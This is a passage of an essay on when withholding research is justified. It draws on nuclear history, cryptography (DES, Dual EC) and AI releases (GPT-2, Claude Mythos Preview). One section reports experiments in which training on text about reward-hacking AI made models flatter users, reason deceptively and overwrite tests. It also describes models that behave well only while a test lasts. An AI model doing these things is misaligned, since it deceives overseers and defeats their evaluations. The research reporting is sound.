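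The refutation changed what theorists can prove without giving anyone a faster way to break a code. A security official might well have worried about it, since ciphers depend on some problems being hard to solve. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's fastest algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number is almost 40,000 digits long, and no computer could store an input that large. Szeider's figure applies only to OpenAI's algorithm, and other researchers published simpler proofs within days.

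The timing fits the independent model very badly. If a rival has a 10% chance of making the discovery in a given year, the chance that it does so within ten days of the first group is about 0.3%. A better explanation is that both companies had recently built models able to do this kind of mathematics, so the chance of discovery jumped for both at about the same time. Researchers outside the companies describe a similar change. *Scientific American* reporter Hall quotes a doctoral student, Ragavan, who says the way he does research has "nothing to do" with how he did it two months earlier.

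A safety researcher who finds a dangerous idea with the help of a widely available AI model should expect others to find it soon. The six-year British delay occurred when few people outside government worked on ciphers, and they had no AI to help them. An idea that depends on unusual expertise or private data may still stay hidden for years. A vague insight about how to build safer systems may also be harder to rediscover than a mathematical result, because AI is unusually well suited to mathematics with a clear statement and a checkable answer.

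### When publication helps attackers

A short delay can still be worthwhile if publishing would do much harm. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a way to judge whether publishing research would help people who want to misuse it more than people trying to prevent misuse. The paper followed the argument over OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, when many AI researchers were borrowing their rules on publication from computer security.

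Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have found the same thing themselves, or if they lack the skill and equipment to use it. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe called a "Goldilocks zone", where they can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. For a faster training method, this zone probably contains companies and governments with large data centres but less inventive researchers than the leading laboratories, which might find the method themselves. A hobbyist could not use the method at scale.

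The effect of a publication also depends on what it contains. A scientific insight mainly helps skilled groups that had nearly found it themselves, while ready-made code helps people who could not have written their own. Trained weights help those who cannot afford to train a model. AI models now write much of the code that a paper leaves out, so withholding the code protects less than it did in 2020.

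Publication helps defenders only if they can act on what they learn. With software flaws they often can, because a company can write a fix within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Nuclear research is at the other extreme from software, since the blueprint of an enrichment centrifuge does not help anyone protect people from a nuclear explosion.

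Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI research favoured defenders less than computer security research did, because many AI attacks exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. People recognise one another by voice, and no software update can change that. Detection software might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and checking every call would be expensive and intrusive. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They did not count the wider benefits of open science, so even in those cases publication might be right overall.

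This argument supports withholding more strongly than anything in the nuclear comparison does, because it depends on what defenders can do rather than on whether AI resembles a bomb. It does not support withholding research that mainly helps defenders, such as methods for detecting deceptive models.

Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected a common excuse for publishing, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They wanted researchers to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. In the rediscovery model, *n* should then count only the groups that would publish the idea. If fifty groups could find an idea but 47 of them would also withhold it, the expected delay rises from 73 days to 3.3 years, before allowing for leaks. The benefit of a norm depends heavily on how many capable groups follow it. But each group that finds the idea and stays silent adds people who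 might leak it, and a single group outside the agreement can undo much of the benefit, as the French refusal in 1939 showed.

### Text about AI as training data

Uranium behaves the same way whatever physicists write about it, but a language model learns from text, including text about AI. If much of that text describes machines that deceive people or seize power, a model may learn to behave as those machines do. AI safety researchers have written a good deal of these descriptions themselves, to warn people.

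Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested part of this worry in "Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking" (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended, for example by altering the test that checks a program. The researchers used language models to write two sets of documents, one describing Anthropic's model, Claude, as a frequent reward hacker and the other as never reward hacking. Neither set contained demonstrations of the behaviour.

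The researchers then trained models further on one set or the other. Models trained on the text about a reward-hacking Claude became more likely to flatter users and reason deceptively, and they sometimes overwrote the tests. Further training of the kind companies normally use to make models helpful and honest removed the most serious behaviour, but subtler effects sometimes remained.

Tice and colleagues went further in "Alignment Pretraining" (2026) and trained models from scratch to control how much text about AI each one saw. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Adding artificial documents about badly behaved AI made the models choose harmful actions more often in test scenarios. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these differences but did not remove them.

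Both experiments show that descriptions of AI can affect how a model behaves, even without instructions or examples. However, they used large quantities of artificial text on a single theme, so they do not show that one essay on AI risk makes any model more dangerous. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so it would leave out most of this material, although a model can learn from an invented story as readily as from an accurate report.

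Secrecy would require researchers to stop warning the public about the behaviour they most want to prevent, and it would not remove decades of fiction already in libraries. Developers can more easily leave the worst material out of the training data, or add better examples, as Tice and colleagues did. Authors can help by including a canary string, an unusual sequence of characters that lets a developer find and exclude a document. The string works only if developers look for it, and a copy or summary of the document may not include it.

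The case is stronger for restricting documents that describe how developers test and monitor their models. A model that has learned the details of a test might recognise it and behave well only while the test lasts. Developers could keep these documents out of training data but still let human researchers read and criticise them, which ordinary secrecy would prevent.

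## Whether hindsight has vindicated secrecy

An idea can stay hidden for years without the secrecy doing any good. Defenders of secrecy therefore need cases where later evidence shows that keeping something secret was right, given what people knew at the time or what followed. Fermi's agreement in 1940 not to publish a graphite measurement is an obvious candidate, and there are others in cryptography and AI.

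People who say that events vindicated a secret may mean that the danger was real, that secrecy reduced it, or that the decision was reasonable at the time. One of these can be true when the others are false. For example, wearing a seat belt is sensible even on a journey without a crash, when the belt does nothing. Historians need records of what the people involved knew to judge whether a decision was reasonable, but to judge whether secrecy reduced a danger, they have to guess what would have happened if somebody had published.

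### The graphite measurement

Graphite in a reactor had to slow neutrons without absorbing them. An atom of boron, a common impurity in graphite, is about 200,000 times as likely as a carbon atom to absorb a neutron, so five boron atoms per million carbon atoms double the absorption. Whether graphite would work therefore depended on impurities that chemists in 1940 could barely detect.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, in Heidelberg, packed bricks of Siemens graphite into a sphere and measured how far neutrons spread through it before the material absorbed them. This distance, the diffusion length *L*, came to about 36 centimetres. From it they calculated the graphite's absorption,

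σₐ = 1/(3*N*²σₛ*L*²),

where *N* is the number of atoms in a given volume and σₛ measures how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. The answer was 9.2 millibarns, a millibarn being a very small unit of area that physicists use for the chance of a nuclear reaction. Bothe then burned some of the graphite and found that the ash accounted for only 1.7 millibarns, which left 7.5 for the carbon itself. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist in the German project, had predicted 3. A colleague had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8. Bothe concluded that even the purest carbon industry could make would hardly do, and the Germans came to rely on heavy water, which was very scarce.

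After the war Heisenberg blamed Bothe for this. *Piles of piles* (2020) gives the usual account, in which Bothe should have measured a diffusion length of about 50 centimetres and his error had profound consequences for the German programme. If so, American secrecy may have mattered a great deal. In April 1940 Fermi and Anderson had measured carbon's absorption at 3.0 millibarns, exactly what Heisenberg had predicted. If German physicists had read that figure in a journal, they would have had good reason to distrust Bothe's sample, look for boron in it and ask for purer graphite.

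Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute nearly every step of this story in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They recalculated Bothe's result with modern data and got 7.7 millibarns. His main mistake was using too low a value for scattering, which the Americans also used. The Siemens graphite did absorb too many neutrons. Bothe missed the boron because some of it escapes when graphite burns, which nobody fully understood until the 1950s. Fermi burned a sample of American graphite in the same month and was equally puzzled to find less than half the absorption he expected. Szilard guessed that boron was escaping as vapour, but a physicist at the graphite company told him the loss would be small.

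The Germans also found the boron without American help. By April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen had measured about seven boron atoms per million in the Siemens graphite. The German Army mentioned the impurity in its February 1942 review of the project but still rejected graphite, because it considered purer carbon practically impossible to produce. Fermi's figure of 3.0 was partly luck, since his method also had errors, and the Americans got 4.9 when they repeated the measurement in 1942.

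The Americans had better raw material. Manufacturers make graphite from coke, and in the winter of 1941–42 two physicists visited a Pennsylvania company that was using exceptionally pure petroleum coke from a nearby refinery. The government then gave graphite its highest production priority, and a larger manufacturer ran its furnaces hotter and for twice as long. Siemens had stopped receiving American petroleum coke in January 1940, and the German steel industry was short of all kinds of coke.

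Historians such as Mark Walker had already warned against taking Heisenberg's account at face value, and they put more weight on cost and wartime priorities. By the end of 1941 Germany faced a long war, and the Army would support uranium research only if it was certain to produce something useful in the foreseeable future. Publishing an American figure would not have changed that condition, though it might have made a few officials more hopeful.

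Part of the case for secrecy still holds. The figure would have reached Germany in mid-1940, before Bothe's experiment, and a Siemens manager later said that his company could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite that year. But the Americans wanted 250 tons for their large-scale experiment, and a small quantity would have been enough to settle the physics but not to run an experiment of that size.

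The danger was real, since Hanford's graphite reactors later produced the plutonium for American bombs and German physicists were seriously considering the same material. Withholding one number was also reasonable, because it did Fermi little harm and nobody at Columbia could have known the state of German coke supplies. There is much less evidence that the secret held Germany back.

### Flerov and the missing papers

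Secrecy about fission also drew attention to the work it was meant to hide. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. In 1942, while a lieutenant in the Red Army, he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to a short profile in Scientific Russia, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he inferred that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet bomb project. The Nuclear Museum says he also wrote to the physicist Igor Kurchatov that year.

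Stalin's government had sources other than Flerov's letter. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence reported the British and American efforts shortly after the German invasion of June 1941. The letter may have added a scientist's authority to the spies' reports. In 1943 the government recalled Flerov from the front because intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

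Suppression had backfired in the way that Bostrom later described, but that does not show that the physicists should have kept publishing. Flerov inferred from the missing papers that a project existed, but he learned nothing from their absence about how to make plutonium. Had the papers been published, a Soviet physicist would have learned both. Still, the silence revealed the project, which reduced the net benefit of the wartime secrecy. This harm is greatest when a field has published freely and then stops, because expert readers notice the gap. An AI company that stops publishing on one kind of training method invites the same inference.

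### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1977 the National Bureau of Standards adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for the government's unclassified data. IBM had designed it with technical help from the NSA. The bureau published the whole cipher, so anyone could build or attack it, but IBM did not explain some of the design choices.

DES scrambles a message in 64-bit blocks, putting each block through 16 rounds of mixing under a secret 56-bit key. Every round uses eight substitution tables, called S-boxes, which each turn six bits into four. The cipher's security depends on these tables because everything else in it can be undone with elementary algebra. Outsiders could read every entry in the tables but could not tell why IBM had chosen it, and many suspected a trap door, a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages. At a workshop in September 1977, participants complained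 that IBM would not share all its design criteria. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), IBM answered that the NSA's tests had produced sensitive information, which the agency had asked it not to discuss.

An explanation became possible once other people found the sensitive information themselves. In 1988, the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began work on a new way to attack ciphers. Their *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* calls the method differential cryptanalysis because it follows the difference between two related messages through the cipher.

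The attacker arranges for a machine that holds the secret key to encrypt two messages, *a* and *b*, that differ in known places. The cipher mixes in key bits *k* with an operation written ⊕, which flips a message bit wherever the key bit is 1. The same flips happen to both messages, so the difference between them stays the same:

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*.

The key cancels out of the difference between the two inputs. The tables then turn each difference into another, and some output differences are more likely than others. For one input difference to the first table, eight of the 32 possible input pairs produce the same output difference. An attacker can combine these likely steps into a prediction for the whole cipher, encrypt an enormous number of message pairs, and look for pairs whose results match the prediction. Those pairs reveal bits of the key.

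Don Coppersmith, who had helped to design the tables, finally explained them in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He wrote that the IBM team had known the technique by 1974 and had built the tables to resist it. Under one of IBM's rules, no more than eight of the 32 pairs could share an output difference, so each table the difference passes through cuts the chance of a correct prediction to a quarter or less. Other rules forced the difference through many tables, on average at least 1.6 a round. An attacker must predict twelve rounds, or about 19 tables. If the tables behave independently, the prediction is correct at most once in 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion, tries. Biham and Shamir estimated that their attack would need about 160 trillion messages, all encrypted on the target's own machine, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

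He had an obvious interest in defending his own work and said he held strong opinions about it. But anyone can check the published tables against his rules, and other researchers had already worked out several of the rules themselves.

The NSA's influence on the key length looks less innocent. According to a declassified NSA history, a good public cipher would protect American communications, which the Soviet Union had been intercepting on a large scale, but foreign governments and drug traffickers might use it too. The agency helped IBM strengthen the cipher's tables but also tried to persuade it to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so trying them all took 256 times less work than with a 64-bit key. The Senate committee's public summary reported only that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient, and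 that the agency had not tampered with the design.

Outsiders could judge the key's length far better than the tables, since anyone can count the possible keys and estimate what the computers would cost. At a workshop in August 1976, most participants thought that a machine costing $10 million to $12 million could try every key in between six months and ten years. One predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine would need only a day. The critics were right to worry, since in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

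Hindsight has therefore vindicated the design of DES's tables but not its short key. The decision to hide differential cryptanalysis kept a dangerous technique secret for about sixteen years, until Sean Murphy and then Biham and Shamir published the method from 1990 onwards. Researchers used it against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Coppersmith wrote that disclosure would have weakened America's advantage over other countries in cryptography, but nobody outside the agencies knows how much intelligence the delay produced. The secrecy also harmed civilian designers like NTT's, who went on building ciphers without knowing about a serious attack. De Meyer and Vaudenay note in *DES S-box Generator* that the design criteria stayed secret until 1994, about four years after the attack they concealed was published.

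### Dual_EC_DRBG

Cryptographers who trusted an unexplained choice in Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, made a mistake, although the history of DES might encourage such trust in official standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the bureau's successor, published Dual EC in June 2006 as one of four approved methods for generating random numbers. Computers need such numbers to make secret keys, and an eavesdropper who can predict them can read the messages.

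Dual EC uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points can be multiplied by whole numbers. The multiplication is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. The generator holds a secret number *s*. To produce output, it calculates the point *sQ* and releases most of that point's horizontal coordinate. Its next secret number is the horizontal coordinate of *sP*.

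Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. From one stretch of output they can reconstruct *sQ*, after at most 65,536 guesses at the part the generator held back. They then multiply it by *d*:

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*.

That gives them the generator's next secret number, from which they can compute all its later output. The attack requires *d*, so a designer can rule it out by choosing *Q* through a public procedure that leaves nobody knowing *d*.

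Outsiders learned much of this early, as Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) describe in *Dual EC*. In March 2006, before NIST published the standard, Kristian Gjøsteen showed that the output was measurably biased, a basic fault in a random number generator. Two Dutch researchers improved his attack in May. Dual EC was also thousands of times slower than the alternatives. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed publicly that whoever had chosen the generator's elliptic-curve points could have kept a back door. The security writer Bruce Schneier told people not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have, the 'secret numbers'", and kept the generator in the standard.

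The outsiders had proved that a key to the back door must exist, but not that anyone held it. In September 2013, newspapers reported on classified memos leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, which appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products. Emails released in 2014 showed that a NIST cryptographer had asked in 2004 where *Q* came from. A colleague replied that *Q* could have been generated by a safer procedure, but that the NSA had rejected the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

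Bernstein and his co-authors also helped test whether the back door worked in practice. Since nobody outside the NSA knows the original *d*, the researchers replaced the points in several commercial programs with their own. In most tests, a small cluster of computers took between a few seconds and about three hours to recover the generator's secret number. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, has defended the agency, saying it wanted Dual EC for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow. His explanation is hard to reconcile with the payment to RSA Security.

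DES and Dual EC looked much alike to an outsider. Each contained unexplained numbers that the NSA had influenced, and in each case officials asked for trust. But the outsider could have asked what an honest explanation would reveal. Explaining the DES tables would have revealed a powerful attack, whereas choosing *Q* by a public procedure would have revealed nothing, so the refusal to do so was itself a reason for suspicion. An AI researcher who hears that a colleague has withheld something can ask a similar question. A group that cannot publish an idea can usually still say when it made the decision, who reviewed it and roughly what kind of harm it fears.

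Hindsight has not vindicated the secrecy around Dual EC for the public. The secret put the standard's users at risk, and the longer it lasted, the more products contained the weakness. The NSA presumably thought its decision was reasonable, but it was reasonable only if the intelligence was worth more than the security of the people relying on the standard.

### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Secrecy in AI has a shorter history to judge. In the two best-known cases, companies withheld finished models, which outsiders can test, rather than ideas of the kind that infohazard norms cover.

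In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 1.5 billion. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version released in August, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Another group showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. In its final announcement OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

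Other groups could build GPT-2 themselves. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five that had replicated it, and Nvidia had trained a version over five times as large. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an independent researcher who said he had copied the model and would release it in defiance of OpenAI. The researcher, Connor Leahy, changed his mind and later became responsible for keeping Conjecture's secrets.

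The danger of GPT-2 therefore seems to have been small, and nobody can say whether the nine-month delay reduced it. The decision to delay is easier to defend, because OpenAI did not know how people would use the model, waiting had few drawbacks, and the company used the time to collect evidence. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would need historical examples of how to handle risky work and had to create them. Oren Etzioni, who ran another AI institute, approved of the gradual release but doubted that it deserved so much fanfare.

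Anthropic had stronger evidence of danger when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company said the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access to selected organisations, with up to $100 million in credits, so that they could fix their own systems first. It did not plan a general release. The programmer Simon Willison, who was not one of the partners, thought the risks were credible and that giving defenders extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

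*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, gave independent support. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

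Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured how well models exploit known flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, plausibly three to thirteen. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, and its release had not led to a catastrophe. Sceptics who saw little difference between the two models were often looking at results for an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

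The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. In May, the number of serious flaws reported by twenty-one large organisations was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but the organisations had also started spending far more on looking for them. The model found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, and raised four false alarms. Earlier AI tools had apparently already found most of curl's flaws.

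These results are fairly convincing evidence of the danger, at least for writing attacks. They also put a rough limit on how long the restriction could help, since a rival on the trend line would match the model in about seven months, and GPT-5.5 was only about four months behind. But a few months are useful to people who can repair software in that time. Palo Alto Networks, a security company and Anthropic partner, said that leading AI models had done a year's worth of its security testing in under three weeks. GPT-2's critics and defenders had no comparable repair to make, since OpenAI's best detector caught only about 95% of the model's text, which the company thought too unreliable to use alone.

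Whether the restriction prevented any attacks is harder to determine, because attacks that never happened can't be observed. Even a clear success would be weak evidence about withholding ideas. The AI Security Institute could run Mythos Preview on a test network and publish a score, but outsiders can't test a new training method that a safety researcher keeps secret.

### Which secrets become known

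Somebody disclosed the secret in each of these cases, which weakens them as evidence about secrecy as a whole. If justified secrets come to light more or less often than unjustified ones, the known cases are not representative.

Suppose an organisation keeps 100 secrets, of which 20 are warranted. It is proud of those and eventually reveals 80% of them, or 16. It would rather forget the other 80, and only 20% of them come out, which is also 16. A historian who studies the 32 known cases will find that half of them look vindicated, although the organisation was right only one time in five. In general, if *w* is the share of warranted secrets, and *a* and *b* are the chances that a warranted and an unwarranted secret become known, the share of known cases that look vindicated is

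*wa*/(*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*).

The bias can also run the other way, because journalists and leakers look for scandals and an agency may guard its most valuable secrets longest. The table keeps the true share at 20% and changes only the chances of disclosure.

| Warranted secrets that become known | Unwarranted secrets that become known | Known cases that look vindicated |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 50% |
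| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 80% | 6% |

Coppersmith, a DES designer who wanted to clear his work of suspicion, revealed the reasoning behind its tables, while the truth about Dual EC came largely from a leak. One case where secrecy was justified and one where it wasn't can't show how often the NSA's secrets are justified.

Hindsight is even less help in judging AI safety's infohazard norms. If a group withholds a dangerous idea and nobody ever rediscovers it, outsiders never learn that there was anything to withhold. The cases that become known are mostly failures, like the ban on Roko's basilisk. Defenders can fairly say that this makes the norms look worse than they are, but they cannot cite unseen successes as evidence. MIRI's undisclosed research, for example, might contain many successes or none.

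Historians could correct for the bias if secrets were released on a schedule, regardless of how they made their keepers look. The American 25-year declassification rule does this imperfectly, because agencies can exempt what they most want to keep secret. A research group could do something similar by writing down, whenever it withholds an idea, what harm it expects and by when. It would give the sealed notes to an outsider, who would open a random sample after a few years.

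## Whether secret research can still be checked

Opening a group's sealed notes after a few years might reveal a mistake, but the group could have spent those years building on it. Scientists usually catch errors sooner by publishing, because anyone who doubts a result can try to repeat it. A group that works in secret has to find critics some other way. The American weapons laboratories had some notable successes and some bad failures in doing this, so both sides of the argument about AI safety can cite their record.

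### Peer review inside the fence

A small number of other scientists could read classified weapons research. Westwick (2000), in *Secret Science*, describes how American scientists accepted secrecy during the Cold War, for pragmatic and patriotic reasons, and worked in a classified community with its own conferences, publications and interlocking committees. His later book *The National Labs*, reviewed by Hoddeson (2004), covers six national laboratories between 1947 and 1974. Two of them, Los Alamos and Livermore, designed nuclear weapons, so a designer at one had rivals at the other who understood the physics, could hold the same clearance and had a motive to find mistakes.

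American intelligence agencies still use this approach. In 2013 they started a classified journal for research on computer security, and the NSA later released a redacted list of the contents of its first three volumes. But as the Federation of American Scientists noted in *A Forum for Classified Research on Cybersecurity*, scientists doing classified work cannot take full advantage of peer review, because agencies show the work only to selected readers with security clearances.

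Secrecy can also cut scientists off from other people's work. In an account reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against the laboratory's weapons work, academic scientists refused to send early copies of their articles to people doing classified research. One Los Alamos scientist recalled that his doctoral adviser warned him he would be lost to civilisation. Johnston's *Security and the shaping of identity for nuclear specialists* (2011) compared the early reactor laboratories to monastic orders, which both pampered and confined their members. Many of the scientists and policy analysts quoted in Hoke's *Secret Science In Cold War's Aftermath* thought that keeping classification at its Cold War level did more harm than good.

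### Ulam, Everett and the Super

The best example of secret research correcting itself comes from the hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy by fusing light atomic nuclei. In 1941 Fermi asked Edward Teller whether a fission bomb could ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Teller spent much of the next decade on a design called the Super. Igniting deuterium alone would take a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees, so the designers planned to add tritium, a still heavier form that ignites more easily. Tritium was extremely expensive, since making one kilogram in a reactor used as many neutrons as making 80 kilograms of plutonium. The design was practical only if it needed very little tritium.

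A rough estimate could not settle whether the Super, a proposed hydrogen bomb, would work. Carson Mark, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, explained in *A Short Account of Los Alamos Theoretical Work on Thermonuclear Weapons, 1946-1950* (1974) that the fuel would release energy and lose it at comparable rates, so small errors could change the answer. Most of those who discussed the Super at a secret conference at Los Alamos in April 1946 believed that some version of it would work. Their only machine calculation, on the early computer ENIAC, had left out several important effects because the computer had too little memory.

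At the end of January 1950, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. The faster computers the laboratory was waiting for were still unfinished. Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, and Cornelius Everett, a colleague from the University of Wisconsin, decided to do the calculation by hand. Time's *The Work of Many Men* described it as the same job others had set up for ENIAC.

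Ulam and Everett used the Monte Carlo method, which Ulam had proposed a few years earlier. The mathematician follows a sample of particles, using random numbers to decide what happens to each at every step, instead of solving the equations for every particle at once. If a quarter of the sample escapes, about a quarter of all the particles probably would. The typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the size of the sample, so halving the error takes four times as much work. With slide rules and desk calculators, they could manage only a crude version.

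By the end of February they had found that Teller's estimate of 300 to 600 grams of tritium was far too low. Josephine Elliott, Françoise Ulam and Joan Houston repeated the calculation with several hundred grams more, and the bomb still failed to ignite. Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists during the war, reviewed the figures that summer and thought ignition would probably take a kilogram. A new ENIAC calculation agreed with the hand results. Fermi and Ulam then examined whether the deuterium would keep burning if it did ignite, and in all four attempts it went out. The American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the Super* (2026) gives a similar account, in which calculations by hand and then by machine kept showing that the design would fail.

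This check worked because of conditions that a small research group could partly copy. Ulam worked in the same laboratory as Teller and could see the whole design. Several of the best critics had careers elsewhere, so they did not depend on Teller's goodwill. According to Mark, Bethe and the mathematician John von Neumann each spent about two months a year at Los Alamos in this period, and Fermi about six weeks. Bethe did not want the United States to build the weapon, but the laboratory still let him examine the calculations. The argument was also about a quantity in grams, which different people could calculate separately and compare.

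However, Ulam and Everett's correction came a few weeks after Truman's decision. Fitzpatrick points out in *Teller's Technical Nemeses* that they were not certain of their result, and that nobody did a full calculation of the Super until the late 1960s. The critics found the fault in the old design but did not immediately find a better one. In the autumn of 1950 Fermi suggested that compressing the deuterium would help, but Teller dismissed the idea. A few months later Teller and Ulam made compression central to the design that worked. Los Alamos had only 22 theorists for all its weapons work at the end of 1949, and a larger field might have seen the answer earlier.

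Meanwhile, some of what the laboratory had been keeping secret was wrong. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, had passed on what he knew about the Super. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) quotes a secret history Bethe wrote in 1952, in which he argued that any Soviet programme based on Fuchs's information must have failed in the same way. Nearly every important assumption Fuchs knew about had proved wrong within months of Truman's decision.

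The laboratory also rechecked whether a hydrogen bomb could set fire to the atmosphere or the sea. Teller and the physicist Emil Konopinski had concluded that it could not. From 1950 Gregory Breit, who had organised the censorship of fission papers ten years earlier, re-examined the problem at Yale. He also directed a few graduate students there in studies of the basic physics, which were not secret. According to Mark, the work continued to indicate that ignition was "probably impossible", and that no planned bomb came near the necessary conditions. Time reported more confidently that Konopinski had proved the reaction could not spread "under any circumstances", and its readers had no means of noticing the difference.

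### Oak Ridge and Castle Bravo

Scientists at Los Alamos could question one another fairly freely, but workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge often did not know what they were making. Richard Feynman, who ran a small theory group at Los Alamos as a young physicist, recalled in *Los Alamos From Below* how this nearly led to an accident. Oak Ridge kept getting its measurements of uranium-235 wrong, so his colleague Emilio Segrè insisted on going there despite the Army's objections. Segrè saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium solution through the plant and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way, and they saw no reason not to.

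The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required, and knew that the plant would never hold that much purified uranium at once. It did not know that water slows neutrons and that slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily. Feynman estimated that in water, roughly a hundredth as much uranium could start a chain reaction, which could kill people nearby with radiation, though it would not destroy a city. When he inspected the plant, he found that workers had also stacked boxes of material on both sides of a wall.

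A colonel wanted Feynman to give a plant's staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman answered that the staff could not follow rules they did not understand, and that Los Alamos would take no responsibility for the plant's safety unless he could explain the physics to them. The colonel agreed to let him. The plant's engineers learned to do the calculations themselves and redesigned the equipment.

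Secrecy caused this failure by keeping the people in the plant from learning about a danger that was understood only by people who had never seen the plant. Feynman, a practised storyteller, may have embellished the details. The Manhattan Project as a whole had a good safety record. The Nuclear Museum reports 62 deaths and 3,879 disabling injuries from January 1943 to June 1945, about 62% below the rate in private industry. But these figures would not include a disaster that Segrè happened to prevent.

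Feynman told a similar story about the young men who ran the calculating machines at Los Alamos, who had solved three problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers meant. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, they solved nine in three months, nine times the earlier rate. People who knew what a number stood for could notice when it looked wrong, but some of the improvement must have had other causes, because the group also had a new supervisor and had learned to run several problems at once.

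The Castle Bravo test was a different sort of failure. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* as 5 to 6, a megaton being equal to a million tons of TNT. The actual yield was 15. About 40% of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-6, which produces tritium when a neutron hits it. The designers expected the rest, lithium-7, to contribute very little. But a fast enough neutron can split lithium-7 as well:

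n + ⁷Li → ⁴He + ³H + n.

The reaction produces tritium (³H) and leaves a neutron free to cause further reactions. The designers had not realised how much this would matter, though nobody had kept it from them. A physicist outside the programme might have spotted the problem if the fuel had not been secret, but that is a guess.

Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation. According to *Castle Bravo*, an official history by Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), the unexpected yield was not the main reason, because a bomb of the expected size would have produced a cloud nearly as large and also contaminated the islands. Los Alamos had told the test's commanders on 18 February that the bomb could produce at most 15 megatons, and they had used the maximum yield in planning how to protect people. The night before the test, the planners specifically considered Rongelap,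 the worst affected inhabited atoll, but thought any fallout would take so long to get there that none should arrive. The more serious mistake was therefore about fallout and, like the error about yield, came from ignorance.

Secrecy did more harm afterwards. On 31 March Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the press that the wind had failed to follow the forecast. Nine days later the test's commanders informed the commission that the forecast and actual winds had differed only slightly, but the story about the wind lasted for decades. Kunkle and Ristvet worked for the weapons laboratory and the Defense Department, so they had some interest in defending the planners, but they relied on messages written at the time. Openness might not have prevented the accident, but it would have made the false explanation much harder to maintain.

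### The outcome of MIRI's undisclosed research

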